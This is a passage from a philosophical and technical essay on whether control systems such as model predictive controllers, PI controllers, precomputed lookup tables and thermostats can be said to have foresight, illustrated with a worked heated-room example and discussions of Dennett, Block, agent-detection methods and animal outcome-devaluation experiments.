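A longer horizon changes only the multiplier. With a two-hour horizon, the best second action is −0.05e₁, where e₁ is the error left after the first hour, and the second hour then adds 0.32e₁² to the total being minimized. The first action therefore has to minimize 1.32(0.8e + 8v)² + 64v², which gives v ≈ −0.057e. A third hour makes the multiplier about −0.0577, and no horizon takes it past about −0.0578. Nobody could work out the horizon by watching the heater, because a one-hour controller with a penalty of about 48.5v² behaves just like the two-hour controller with a penalty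 of 64v².

The same thing happens with any linear model and quadratic cost if there are no constraints. Cannon's Oxford lecture notes, *C21 Model Predictive Control* (2023), call MPC in this case a "fixed-term feedback controller". *State Space Realization of MPCs Without Active Constraints* (2003) derives the equivalent controller for a well-known MPC algorithm from 1993.

Limits on the heater's power complicate the law only slightly. With a one-hour horizon, the heater runs at full power at 10 °C or below, stays off at 30 °C or above, and follows u = 1.5 − 0.05T in between. A thermostatic radiator valve has a law of roughly this shape over a much narrower range of temperatures. In many of these valves, a capsule of wax expands as the room warms and gradually closes off the hot water, and few people would say that the wax predicts anything.

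Even the controller that has to warm the room by 7:00 reduces to a formula. If the occupant wants a temperature R two hours from now, the setting is

u₀ = (R − 8 − 0.64T)/6.4

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at the limit. For R = 20 and T = 10 this gives 0.875, as before. The formula includes no predicted temperature, although 0.64 is 0.8², the fraction of today's warmth that would survive two hours.

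Clipping the unconstrained formula at the limits doesn't always reproduce MPC. In one of Cannon's examples, a plant with two state variables responds slowly and oscillates when the controller does this. MPC does better because it takes the limits into account when it plans, and its control law is just more complicated than a clipped formula.

### A model hidden in a running total

Engineers can also start from an explicit model and end up with a controller that most people would call model-free. In internal model control, the controller runs a model alongside the plant, gives both the same action and compares their outputs. Rivera, Morari and Skogestad (1986) showed in *Internal model control* that, for many models used in the process industries, designing a controller this way leads to a PID controller, occasionally with an extra filter.

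The heated room is a first-order plant, meaning that its temperature approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the remaining distance. Measure temperatures relative to the outdoors, and let y be the room's temperature, r the setpoint and m the temperature in the model. The model is

τm′ + m = ku

where m′ is the rate of change of m. For this room, k is 40 °C, the eventual rise at full power, and τ is about 4.5 hours. The derivation has four steps.

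1. The difference y − m is the part of the measured temperature that the model doesn't explain, perhaps because of an open window. The controller corrects the setpoint by this amount, to w = r − (y − m).
2. It chooses the power that makes the model's temperature approach w smoothly, so that λm′ = w − m. The engineer picks λ, which sets how quickly the room should respond. The power needed is u = (τm′ + m)/k.
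3. Substituting for w gives λm′ = r − y + m − m = r − y. The model's temperature cancels on the right, so m is just the accumulated error divided by λ.
4. Putting this into the formula for the power gives u = (τ/kλ) × [(r − y) + (accumulated error)/τ].

The last line is a PI controller. Its gain is τ/kλ and its integral time, the constant that divides the accumulated error, is τ. *Model based control design* (Isaksson, 1999) derives the same settings in another notation. If λ is two hours, the heater gets 0.056 of full power for each degree of present error and 0.0125 for each degree-hour of accumulated error. Isaksson also applies the method to a distillation column whose product takes 200 minutes to complete most of its response to a change in reflux, the liquid returned to the top of the column. Setting λ to 10 minutes gives a PI controller with a gain of 22.2 and an integral time of 200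 minutes.

Isaksson says that essentially any conventional controller can also be written in IMC form. Engineers often write each part of a control loop as a transfer function, a factor that multiplies that part's input signal. If G is the model and Q is the part of an IMC controller that computes the action, the equivalent conventional controller is F = Q/(1 − QG). Solving for Q gives Q = F/(1 + FG), which converts a conventional controller to IMC form.

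Step 3 shows that the PI controller's running total is the model's temperature in different units, so we can't conclude that the controller has no model just because it stores only that total and two constants. Suppose a steady draft forces the heater to run at 0.6 of full power to hold 20 °C. The running total divided by λ is then 24 °C, the temperature the room would reach at that power without the draft. The controller has calculated this temperature even though no one labeled it as a temperature.

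According to *Summary of IMC-Based PID Controller Design for Stable Processes*, part of a process control textbook, this equivalence is exact for stable plants without a time delay but not for those with one. Skogestad and Grimholt (2011), in *The SIMC method for smooth PID controller tuning*, replace the delay with a simple approximation to get a PI controller. Isaksson notes that the exact controller needs a delay of its own, and so has to store actions whose effects haven't yet appeared. Someone who saw only the behavior of such a controller could infer that it stored more than a running total. Also, the model in IMC calculates what the thermometer should read now and doesn't compare possible futures, so the equivalence casts doubt on whether a device contains a model but has less bearing on whether it tries out actions in one.

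### Every continuous law solves some optimization problem

A more general challenge is that every continuous feedback law, meaning every control law without sudden jumps, is the solution to some parametric convex program. Baes, Diehl and Necoara (2008) prove this in *Every Continuous Nonlinear Control System Can be Obtained by Parametric Convex Programming*, though their proof doesn't provide a practical way to compute the program. A convex program is the problem of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function over a set with no dents or holes. It is parametric if the best action depends on a quantity that comes from outside, such as a thermometer reading. The paper also shows that MPC is a special case of this kind of problem.

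Later results do so for a narrower class of laws, the continuous piecewise affine functions. A piecewise affine function divides the possible states into regions with flat boundaries and uses a linear formula plus a constant in each region. The radiator valve's law is an example, with one region below 10 °C, one between 10 and 30 °C, and one above. Hempel, Goulart and Lygeros (2013) prove in *Every Continuous Piecewise Affine Function Can Be Obtained by Solving a Parametric Linear Program* that any such continuous function can be read off from the solution of a problem in which the cost and all the constraints are linear. Some of these functions can't be the unique solution because they bend both up and down. Hempel and colleagues split each of them into a part that bends only up and a part that bends only down, solve for both, and add the answers. This needs at most twice as many variables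 as the original function has outputs.

In *Inverse parametric convex programming problems via convex liftings*, Nguyen, Olaru and colleagues (2014) use only one extra variable and apply the result to MPC. They prove that an MPC problem with a horizon of at most two steps can reproduce any continuous piecewise affine law. In their example, they recover the law of a controller that plans five steps ahead with a two-step horizon.

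The method uses a convex lifting, an idea dating to James Clerk Maxwell in the 1860s. If the regions are drawn on a flat sheet, the lifting raises the sheet into a bowl with flat faces so that each region lies under exactly one face. The height of the bowl is the extra variable, z. For the radiator valve, with the temperature restricted to between 0 and 40 °C, z can fall from 1 to 0 over the first region, stay at 0 over the second and rise back to 1 over the third. The corners of the regions then have the following values.

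| Room temperature, T | Heater power, u | Height, z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 °C | 1 | 1 |
| 10 °C | 1 | 0 |
| 30 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 0 | 1 |

The problem is to minimize z, subject to the constraint that T, u and z together are a weighted average of these four rows. Suppose the thermometer reads 15 °C. An equal mix of the first and third rows gives 15 °C, with u = 0.5 and z = 0.5. Three parts of the second row to one part of the third also gives 15 °C, but with u = 0.75 and z = 0. No other mixture that gives 15 °C has z = 0, so the solution is u = 0.75, which is the valve's setting at that temperature.

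Nguyen and colleagues turn this into an MPC problem by letting z be the planned input for the second step. In the heated room, z would be the heater setting for the following hour. The problem now has the standard form, with a present state, two planned actions, constraints and a cost to minimize. But according to *Implications of Inverse Parametric Optimization in Model Predictive Control*, practical applications typically lead to problems that the method can't invert directly, and the paper adapts it to regions that have no convex lifting.

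These theorems threaten any definition of foresight that depends only on behavior. The argument runs as follows.

1. Whether a controller looks ahead depends only on its behavior, which means its control law.
2. A controller looks ahead if its law is the solution to an MPC problem.
3. Every continuous piecewise affine law is the solution to an MPC problem.
4. Therefore every controller with such a law looks ahead, including the radiator valve.

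The conclusion even covers a heater stuck at half power, since a constant is a piecewise affine law. The theorems don't cover an on-off thermostat, because its law jumps, but it too can easily be described as an optimizer, one that chooses u from 0 and 1 to minimize u(T − 20). Almost every controller therefore meets the description "behaves like a predictive optimizer".

The third premise is a theorem, so a critic has to reject one of the first two. The second is weak because the two-step problem is MPC only in form. Ordinary MPC scores predicted states, but neither the cost nor the constraints in Nguyen and colleagues' construction include any. Replacing the 0.8 in the room's model with any other number would therefore not change the controller's action. The constraints already contain the control law, since the first two columns of the table are the valve's settings at four temperatures.

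The planned second action is also a dummy variable. At 40 °C, the "plan" for the next hour is to run the heater at full power. At 15 °C, the plan is to turn the heater off, but an hour later the room is at 18 °C and the controller sets the heater to 0.6. This shows only that the MPC format is flexible enough to express control laws that have nothing to do with prediction. It is not a flaw in the theorem, which Nguyen and colleagues offer as a way to make controllers less complex.

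One could repair the second premise by requiring an accurate model of the plant and a cost that scores the predicted temperatures. Engineers have long studied a version of this requirement, asking when a given multiplier is optimal for some quadratic cost. In the heated room, the multiplier always lies between 0 and −0.1, whatever the penalty on v² and the horizon. This excludes a multiplier of −0.15, which would overshoot, and any positive multiplier, which would heat the room more the warmer it got. But it still includes a radiator valve with a multiplier of −0.05, because that multiplier is the exact solution to a sensible problem with an accurate model. The repaired premise separates good regulators from bad ones, but a valve can regulate well without predicting anything.

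### Changing the stored model

A better remedy is to reject the first premise and look inside the controller. We can change the model it stores, leave the plant alone, and check whether its actions change in the way that would suit a plant fitting the new model. A change in its actions is not enough by itself, since almost any damage to a controller will change them somehow.

The controller that has to warm the room by 7:00 passes this test. If someone changes the stored 0.8 to 0.9, the setting at 5:00 drops to about 0.54, which would be right for a better-insulated room. The real room reaches only 12.3 °C by 6:00, so the controller switches to full power, but the room is still only at 17.9 °C at 7:00. Anyone who knew about the false model could have predicted this failure in detail. The two-step problem constructed from the valve's law fails the test, because changing its model of the room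 has no effect.

The valve has no separate setting for the room's insulation. Its multiplier combines the insulation, the strength of the heater and the penalty on heater power in a single number. Changing the multiplier from −0.05 to about −0.056 would suit a room that kept nine-tenths of its warmth each hour, but it would equally suit the original room if the penalty were about 50 instead of 64.

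By this test, the PI controller stores part of a model. Its law can be written as u = (1/kλ) × [τ(r − y) + accumulated error]. The constant τ, which describes how slowly the room responds, appears separately and can be changed by itself. But k and λ appear only as a product, so one cannot tell from the controller whether a large value reflects a powerful heater or an engineer's preference for a slow response. This suggests that having a model can be a matter of degree.

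Someone has to decide which stored number is the model, so the test doesn't avoid interpretation, but the choice isn't arbitrary. In the heated-room controller, if we read 0.8 as the fraction of its heat the room keeps each hour, we can correctly predict what the controller will do from any starting temperature and for any target. A bad choice would give wrong predictions in most of these cases.

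Another objection is that a model could be defined more broadly, as any part of a device that carries information about its surroundings. The valve's multiplier would then be a model, since an engineer may have chosen it using facts about the room. But a thermometer would also be a model, and the term would no longer draw an interesting distinction. The engineer's model also played no part once the valve was installed, since the valve would work just as well if someone had picked the same multiplier by luck.

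The test is hard to apply to explicit MPC, which stores only answers calculated in advance and so may have no model left to change. But when a controller repeats the optimization at every step, using a model is clearly a fact about the controller, and would be even if nobody described it that way. The refinery controller also meets Chrisley's requirement that a prediction inside the system cause its behavior. The inverse theorems therefore don't show that its predictions are merely a way of describing it.

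### Accepting that the answer depends on the description

Dennett takes a different approach to similar questions about beliefs and goals. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance means applying the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance means assuming that it will work as designed. The intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess computer would usually do best with the intentional stance. Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) summarizes the view as saying that anything counts as an intentional system if assuming that it will behave rationally is a useful way to predict it. On this view, one doesn't also have to ask whether it really has beliefs.

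By this standard, the radiator valve could qualify, but describing it this way gains us little. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers a thermostat that closes a switch at noon. One could say that it perceived that the temperature was below 65 °F, wanted it to be 65 °F and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett adds a unity condition, which requires such a description to show what is common to behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many different ways in response to many different stimuli. Describing them all as seeking food shows what they have in common, which a physiological account is unlikely to do. A thermostat's bimetallic strip doesn't need this kind of description, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

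The refinery controller is harder to classify. It adjusts different valves in response to different disturbances, and it is useful to describe all of this as keeping the plant within its limits at the lowest cost. But an engineer can give nearly the same description by reading out the cost function and constraints. An animal has no written cost function, so the intentional stance adds less for the controller than for the animal.

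Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device description gives a system's outputs directly as a function of its inputs. An agent description gives a goal and derives the outputs by working out what would best achieve it. An observer who starts out undecided then calculates

P(agent | behavior) = M_g/(M_d + M_g)

where M_g and M_d are the average probabilities that the agent descriptions and the device descriptions give to the observed behavior. Orseau and colleagues explain why the thermostat is such a popular borderline case. "Start heating if the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setpoint" are about equally simple.

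They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle reacted only to the square in front of it and its last move, while in the agent descriptions it was heading for one of the balloons. Both allowed for occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favored the agent description by more than 900 to one. The odds also favored the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because no simple set of reactions would have got it there.

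The experimenters could choose the triangle's moves themselves, so these results are about the path, not whatever produced it. The results also depend on what the observer assumes. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would have overwhelmingly favored the agent description, while one who didn't would have favored the device description just as strongly.

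This approach handles the inverse theorems well. It allows the radiator valve to be described as an optimizer, but weighs that description against simpler ones. The two-step problem includes the valve's law in its constraints and adds a height for each corner, so it is longer than the law itself. In the most general version of the method, each extra bit in a description halves its initial weight, so the optimizer description gets less weight than the law.

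For the refinery, the answer depends on how one measures the complexity of a description. A model and a cost function are much shorter than a full table of the controller's responses. But the device description could also be a program that runs the optimizer, which would be longer than the agent description only by the fixed length of the optimization routine. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing descriptions for the computing time they use. This would unfairly favor agent descriptions, because their optimization time isn't counted, so they suggest handicapping agent descriptions. Whether the refinery controller counts as an agent could depend on the size of the handicap.

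A more basic problem with using this method to define foresight is that it looks only at behavior. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play at a high level by reacting to the present position, without searching through future moves. Describing it as trying to win is far simpler than listing its weights, so there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it. The heated-room controller, by contrast, compares predicted futures every hour, yet a short formula describes its behavior just as well.

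## Whether the future must be computed at the moment of action

Online MPC solves an optimization problem at every time step. In explicit MPC, engineers solve that problem in advance for every state the plant might reach and store the answers as a table of simple formulas. The controller then measures the state, finds the matching row and evaluates its formula. It acts exactly as the online controller would, but without comparing possible futures as it runs. If foresight means predicting consequences and choosing accordingly, whether explicit MPC has it depends on whether the prediction must happen when the controller acts or can happen months earlier on an engineer's computer.

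### Solving the problem in advance

*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) showed how to compute the control law in advance for plants with linear models, quadratic cost functions and limits on actions and states. It proved that the law is continuous and piecewise linear, so the controller only has to evaluate a known function when it acts.

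The pieces come from the constraints. A constraint is active when the best plan is exactly at its limit, for example by holding a valve fully open. If we knew which constraints were active in the present state, we could treat them as equations and ignore the rest. Because the slope of a quadratic cost is linear, we could then find the lowest-cost plan by solving linear equations, and the answer would be a linear formula in the state plus a constant. That formula stays correct as the state varies, until the plan reaches another limit or can be improved by moving away from one. A different set of constraints then becomes active, and a different formula applies.

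The number of regions therefore depends on how many combinations of active constraints occur. In their lecture slides *Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Kvasnica count 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations to check for a small problem with two state variables, two inputs and a five-step horizon. Most never occur, since a valve can't be fully open and fully closed at once, but the number that do is hard to guess. In *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Zeilinger show that the same two-variable problem can produce 11, 39 or 315 regions, depending on how heavily the cost function penalizes the input.

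Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026), in *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming*, computed the regions for a simulated 32-tray distillation column, approximated with two state variables. Planning one minute ahead in ten steps gave 23 regions. Treating time as continuous gave five, each corresponding to a recognizable strategy. The controller can hold the reflux at its upper limit for the whole minute, hold it there and then move off it, do either of these at the lower limit, or stay between the limits throughout. Dividing the minute into steps produces more regions because the controller can then reach or leave a limit at any of several steps.

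*Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (2025) says the main challenge for the method is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the horizon. Engineers have mostly used it for small problems, with one or two inputs and up to about ten state variables. A table for the olefins plant, with its 283 inputs, would be infeasible. In *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, Silva and Silvestre (2026) argue that better algorithms have removed the limit on the horizon, at least for steering one spacecraft toward another. Their table covers a horizon of 51 steps, takes up 10.5 megabytes and produces an action in less than 300 nanoseconds. It would fit in the flight computer of a small satellite, though so far they have tested it only in simulation.

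One advantage of a precomputed table is speed. For a controller that keeps a computer processor from overheating, Jones and Kvasnica estimate that a table of 17,969 numbers gives an answer in 145 nanoseconds, about 400 times faster than a commercial optimizer. A table also has a known worst-case computation time, whereas an online solver may occasionally take longer than the time available. The work left for the running controller is so simple that, in *Explicit Model Predictive Control with Quantum Encryption* (Mi, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a remote server does part of it on encrypted numbers, without ever having the plant's state in readable form.

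### The heated room as a table

The heated room is small enough to solve by hand for every starting temperature. If the room is at T degrees at 5:00, the settings for the next two hours must satisfy

6.4u₀ + 8u₁ = 20 − 0.64T

As before, the optimal plan heats in the first hour only if full power in the second is not enough. Setting u₁ = 1 gives u₀ = (12 − 0.64T)/6.4, or 1.875 − 0.1T, which is full power at 8.75 °C and zero at 18.75 °C. Below 8.75 °C, even two hours at full power are not enough, and a controller with a soft constraint comes as close as possible to meeting it. Above 18.75 °C, heating in the second hour alone is enough.

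| Room at 5:00 | Best plan | Heater setting at 5:00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.75 °C or below | Full power in both hours | 1 |
| 8.75 to 18.75 °C | Full power after 6:00, the rest before | 1.875 − 0.1T |
| 18.75 °C or above | No heating before 6:00 | 0 |

The table gives 0.875 at 10 °C, the same as online MPC, and the two agree at every other temperature. The complete plan has a fourth region, because above 31.25 °C the heater also stays off after 6:00. The table doesn't need a separate entry for this region, since the first action is the same on both sides of that temperature.

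Without the middle column, this is an ordinary proportional thermostat, whose power falls steadily as the room warms. The law for 6:00 is 2.5 − 0.1T, which runs from full power at 15 °C to zero at 25 °C. The whole controller is a proportional thermostat with a clock that moves its working range up by 6.25 degrees at 6:00.

The control law still reflects the calculation about 7:00. Throughout the middle region, the 5:00 setting brings the room to exactly 15 °C at 6:00, because 0.8T + 8(1.875 − 0.1T) = 15. That is the lowest temperature from which one hour at full power can reach 20 °C. A controller that predicted only one hour ahead, with a target of 15 °C for 6:00, would follow the same law. Solving the problem in advance replaces a requirement about 7:00 with one about 6:00, so the running controller no longer needs to take 7:00 into account.

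### Two machines that act alike

Suppose the online controller runs the heating in one bedroom and the table runs it in an identical bedroom. If foresight is a matter of behavior, either both have it or neither does. But then a thermostat with a clock can also have foresight, even though nothing in it compares possible futures, and even if its maker chose the right settings by luck. If foresight is a matter of computation, the online controller may have it while the table doesn't, even though the two bedrooms have the same temperatures and heating bills.

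Engineers have built such pairs. A power converter changes electricity from one form to another by opening and closing switches, and one common kind of MPC chooses the switch settings by trying every available combination in a model. *A Simple and Extremely Efficient Predictive Control for Power Converters* (2026) describes a method that finds the same best combination without trying the others. In experiments, it controlled the converter just as well with 12% of the computation. An engineer would call this a better version of the same controller, but someone who thinks foresight consists in comparing futures has to say that the new version lacks it.

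*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on an AI forum, quotes a similar example from the researcher Rohin Shah. One tic-tac-toe player searches possible continuations of the game, while another looks up every move in a giant table. They play identically, but intuitively only the one that searches seems to be pursuing a goal.

The philosopher Ned Block made an argument of this kind about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and prints its next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. He attributed any intelligence in its replies to the programmers who had selected the conversations. He concluded that whether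 behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

If Block is right about intelligence, the same could easily be true of foresight, and the lookup table in the bedroom would then lack it. Critics have often objected that nobody could build the machine in his example, because it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe, but Block needed it to be possible only in principle. The objection doesn't apply to foresight, since a table for the heated bedroom fits on a postcard.

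The table in the bedroom also differs from Block's in that it doesn't store a separate response for each situation. Its three formulas cover infinitely many temperatures, including many that no engineer considered individually. Covering many cases with a short rule doesn't give it a better claim to foresight than a list of replies, because a radiator valve also responds correctly to infinitely many temperatures without looking ahead.

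It is fairly natural to say that two things can act alike but differ in foresight. One chess player may play the first ten moves of a game from memory while another works out the same moves at the board. Only the second looked ahead during the game. This difference is easy to accept because we expect it to show as soon as an opponent plays something unusual. The bedroom case seems more puzzling because its description rules out anything unusual.

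Adlam and colleagues require an agent to work out the likely results of its possible actions, and they consider whether it could use a lookup table instead. They argue that the table would need an entry for every variation in things such as the weather, the buses, the timing and the agent's goals, which is infeasible in any complex setting. Given an unfamiliar input or a new goal, an agent using the table could only interpolate naively between entries.

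Explicit MPC shows that the first part of this reply is too pessimistic about tables. The formula is exact inside each region, so the controller isn't interpolating naively when it receives a temperature reading it hasn't had before. Adlam and colleagues are right that a table is infeasible for the largest refinery controllers, but the obstacle is limited memory and computing power. Those limits are a good reason to expect that a machine in a complex environment doesn't use a table, but they don't settle whether a table would have foresight if it could be built.

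Adlam and colleagues also argue that anything that picks the best action across a wide range of situations must in effect contain a model that predicts each action's outcome. In the heated room, whoever prepares the table needs such a model, but the table itself doesn't predict anything. An engineer who knew the target and the general form of the model could calculate the room's insulation and the heater's strength from 1.875 and 0.1. The controller never does this and couldn't use the results. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that, outside the quantum case, the difference between modeling an environment and merely mapping inputs to outputs is a matter of degree.

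Their point about new goals is harder to dismiss, and psychologists have a test for it.

### When the target changes

The test is outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter trains an animal to act for a reward, makes the reward worthless to the animal, and checks whether its behavior changes at once, without new training. Daw explains the reasoning in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*. A rat that presses a lever because it expects and wants cheese should stop when it no longer wants any. A rat that presses out of habit should carry on, because it has only a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, and that link contains no information about cheese.

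Adams (1982), in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, found both patterns. Rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets, some for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500. Adams then taught some of the rats in each group to avoid the pellets by following them with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced pellets, so they couldn't learn anything new about the results of pressing. The rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than the others after 100 rewarded presses, but about as much after 500. Extra practice had apparently turned an action that depended on its result into a habit.

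We can run a version of this on the bedrooms. Just before 5:00, with both rooms at 10 °C, the occupants decide that 18 °C would be warm enough. Online MPC solves the new problem and chooses

u₀ = (18 − 8 − 6.4)/6.4 = 0.5625

The room reaches 12.5 °C at 6:00 and 18 °C at 7:00. The table still gives 0.875, because its formulas were worked out for 20 °C and can't take a different target. A room controlled by the table ends up two degrees too warm and uses 20% more energy. No measurement could reveal this difference while the target stayed at 20 °C, but it appears the first time someone changes the target.

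However, a slightly larger table passes the test too. It takes the temperature and the target, r, as inputs and uses the general formula u₀ = (r − 8 − 0.64T)/6.4, within the heater's limits. When r drops from 20 to 18, the setting drops to 0.5625 immediately. This table still has only three regions, separated by straight lines on a chart of temperature against target, and like the smaller table, it doesn't compare futures. More generally, explicit MPC lets engineers use targets, limits and measured disturbances as inputs to the table. The standard method doesn't allow this for the model or the weights in the cost function, so if someone insulates the walls, the table will be wrong until the engineers compute a new one.

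For a problem as small as the heated room, even the model can be an input. Let a be the fraction of its heat that the room keeps each hour and b the number of degrees that an hour at full power adds. The setting is then

u₀ = (r − b − a²T)/(ab)

With a = 0.9, b = 8 and a target of 20 °C, the formula gives 0.54, the correct setting for the better-insulated room. Its output adjusts correctly when the target or the stored model changes, but it computes only one action, the one it returns.

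Outcome devaluation therefore measures whether changing only the value of a result can change an action, without retraining or redesign. It doesn't measure whether anything predicts or compares results at the moment of action. Daw gives a related warning that sensitivity to devaluation is an observation, while the associations psychologists use to explain it are a theory.

It is more reasonable to infer some kind of search from flexible behavior in rats than in thermostats. Rats adjust to devalued foods, blocked routes and new shortcuts, and they probably don't have a formula ready for every such change. The fact that large tables are infeasible is good evidence that rats search, although it is a poor basis for defining foresight. A thermostat with one room and one target could feasibly use a ready-made formula, and the engineer can open the case to check whether it does.

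### Whether online MPC tries anything out

So far, the online controller has been the example of a machine that actually compares futures. Some online controllers do this, including the Neurothermostat and the power converter's older controller, which try every option in a model.

Other controllers have too many possible plans to try them all, so they take a random sample. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2016) used a method of this kind, path integral control, to drive a one-fifth-scale rally car fast around a dirt track. *Aggressive Driving with Model Predictive Path Integral Control* describes how it works. The controller starts with its previous plan for steering and throttle, makes thousands of copies with random changes, and runs each copy through a model of the car on a graphics processor. It then averages the plans, giving a plan with cost J a weight proportional to

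exp(−J/λ)

so that cheap plans count for much more than expensive ones. The smaller the constant λ, the more the best plans dominate. The car carries out the start of the average, which may be something that the controller never simulated. If a heating controller worked this way and its two best plans began with settings of 0.8 and 1, equally good and far better than the rest, it would set the heater to about 0.9.

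This is a very literal case of trying out actions in a model. A refinery controller that solves a quadratic program may not try out actions at all. Engineers often simplify the problem first by substituting the model into the cost function and the constraints. *Accelerating MPC by online detection of state space sets* (König and Mönnigmann, 2020) describes this step, which removes the predicted states from the problem and leaves only the present state and the planned actions.

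For the task of holding the room at 20 °C with a one-hour horizon, the slope of the cost is 12.8e + 256v, where e is the temperature error and v is the change in heater power. A simple solver starts from v = 0 and repeatedly subtracts 1/512 of the slope. At 18 °C, where e is −2, it produces 0, 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 and so on, approaching the answer, 0.1. Each value is a possible setting and is better than the one before. But the solver never calculates the temperature any of them would produce, because someone had already multiplied the model into the numbers 12.8 and 256.

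Some solvers simulate several futures, while others treat the predicted temperatures as unknowns and solve for them together with the actions. Both kinds give the same answer to the same problem. If foresight required simulating several futures, a refinery's controller could gain or lose it when an engineer updated the software to use a different solver, even though the controller solved its problem anew every minute before and after the update.

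This is a problem for definitions that require a choice among simulated alternatives. The Neurothermostat and the rally car test actions in a model, as Adlam and colleagues' agents and Dennett's Popperian creatures do, but the solver with the simplified problem doesn't. Brains may not clearly meet the requirement either. Daw describes how a network of neurons could settle on the values of all available actions at once, without following imagined paths one by one, if the number of possible situations isn't too large.

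The better response is probably to drop the requirement that a system try out alternatives one by one. In the simplified problem of warming the room by 7:00, the term 0.64T still resembles a forecast, because it is the temperature the room would have at 7:00 if the heater stayed off. If the room starts at 10 °C, that temperature is 6.4 °C, which is 13.6 degrees below the target, and the solver finds the cheapest way to close the gap. A shopper who expects her bill to exceed her cash by $5, and withdraws $5 on the way, has looked ahead without imagining what would happen if she withdrew $1, $2 or $3.

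But this more generous view makes it harder to exclude the larger table, because the same term appears in the formula that takes the target as an input. A table that first computes 0.64T and subtracts it from the target does something quite like what the shopper does. The table with the single formula 1.875 − 0.1T has no such step. Drawing the line here would group the larger table with online MPC and separate it from the single-formula table.

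### Storing the results of looking ahead

Where a table would be too large, engineers can train a neural network to imitate the optimizer. They solve the MPC problem for many sample states and adjust the network until its output is close to the optimizer's first action. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) gives the usual reason for doing this, that the number of pieces in the exact law may grow exponentially with the size of the problem or the horizon. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies the approach to type 1 diabetes. On a small device, an online solver takes an unpredictable number of steps, which makes battery life unpredictable, and an exact table often needs more memory than is available.

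Such a network may contain little that resembles a model. Two simple artificial neurons are enough to compute the 5:00 law of the heated room. Each outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. One receives 1.875 − 0.1T, the other receives 0.875 − 0.1T, and the heater setting is the first output minus the second. At 10 °C this is 0.875 − 0 = 0.875, and at 5 °C it is 1.375 − 0.375 = 1. Adlam and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Richens and others that any system able to carry out long-horizon, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have a predictive model. That may well apply to a large network that handles many goals, but not to two neurons that heat one room for a single goal.

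In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good response to a situation. Direct optimization works out a response when the situation arises. Amortized optimization uses earlier cases to learn a function from situations to good responses, which spreads the work of computation over many later uses. Online MPC is direct, and the imitating network is amortized. The table for explicit MPC belongs with the network, although engineers derive it exactly and don't have to worry about gaps between training examples.

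Many systems both compute at the moment of action and reuse earlier results. König and Mönnigmann's controller solves its optimization problem, works out the region in which the resulting formula holds, and uses that formula until the plant leaves the region. In their examples, this avoided 10% to 40% of the optimizations without changing the actions. Daw suggests that brains may do something similar by storing and reusing the results of earlier searches, and sometimes relying on a stored value partway through a new search. He thinks this makes the division between choosing with and without a model fuzzy, and perhaps false.

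A person can act with foresight without thinking ahead at the moment of action. Someone who decides on Sunday to take the train on Monday if it snows, and on Monday sees snow and goes to the station, has acted with foresight even if she gives it no further thought. The program that prepared the table for the heated room likewise worked out in advance what to do at every temperature the thermometer might show. It used the same model and the same requirement for 7:00 as online MPC, so if online MPC's calculation counts as looking ahead, this one does too. Requiring the calculation to happen at the moment of action would also imply, implausibly, that König and Mönnigmann's controller has foresight at one step, loses it for the next few and then regains it.

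The woman can make a new plan if the trains stop running, but the table has no access to the program that produced it. Any foresight behind the table belongs to the program on the engineer's computer, much as the foresight behind an ordinary timer belongs to the occupant who set it. With a little more hardware, a thermostat could measure its room's insulation, run the program again every night and follow the new table in the morning. It would then have as good a claim to foresight as online MPC, although at 5:00 it would only be multiplying and subtracting.

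## How the controller's predictions compare with foresight in animals and people

Psychologists can't inspect how a bird, an ape or a three-year-old makes decisions the way an engineer can read a thermostat's program, so they have developed behavioral tests that try to separate foresight from instinct and habit. The heated-room controller does surprisingly well on some of these tests, which raises the question of what they measure.

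### Acting for a need that is not yet present

*The evolution of foresight* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 2007) describes human foresight as mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and "pre-live" future ones. It compares this ability with two less flexible ways of preparing for the future. An animal can learn that a sound means food is coming, but it depends on the sound to trigger its salivation. General knowledge allows more freedom because a person can apply it without a prompt. Mental time travel also draws on memories of particular events to construct new ones, such as next week's dinner party, with its guests, menu and likely topics of conversation. Remembering and imagining seem to be linked, since amnesic patients who can't answer simple questions about yesterday have just as much trouble saying what might happen tomorrow.

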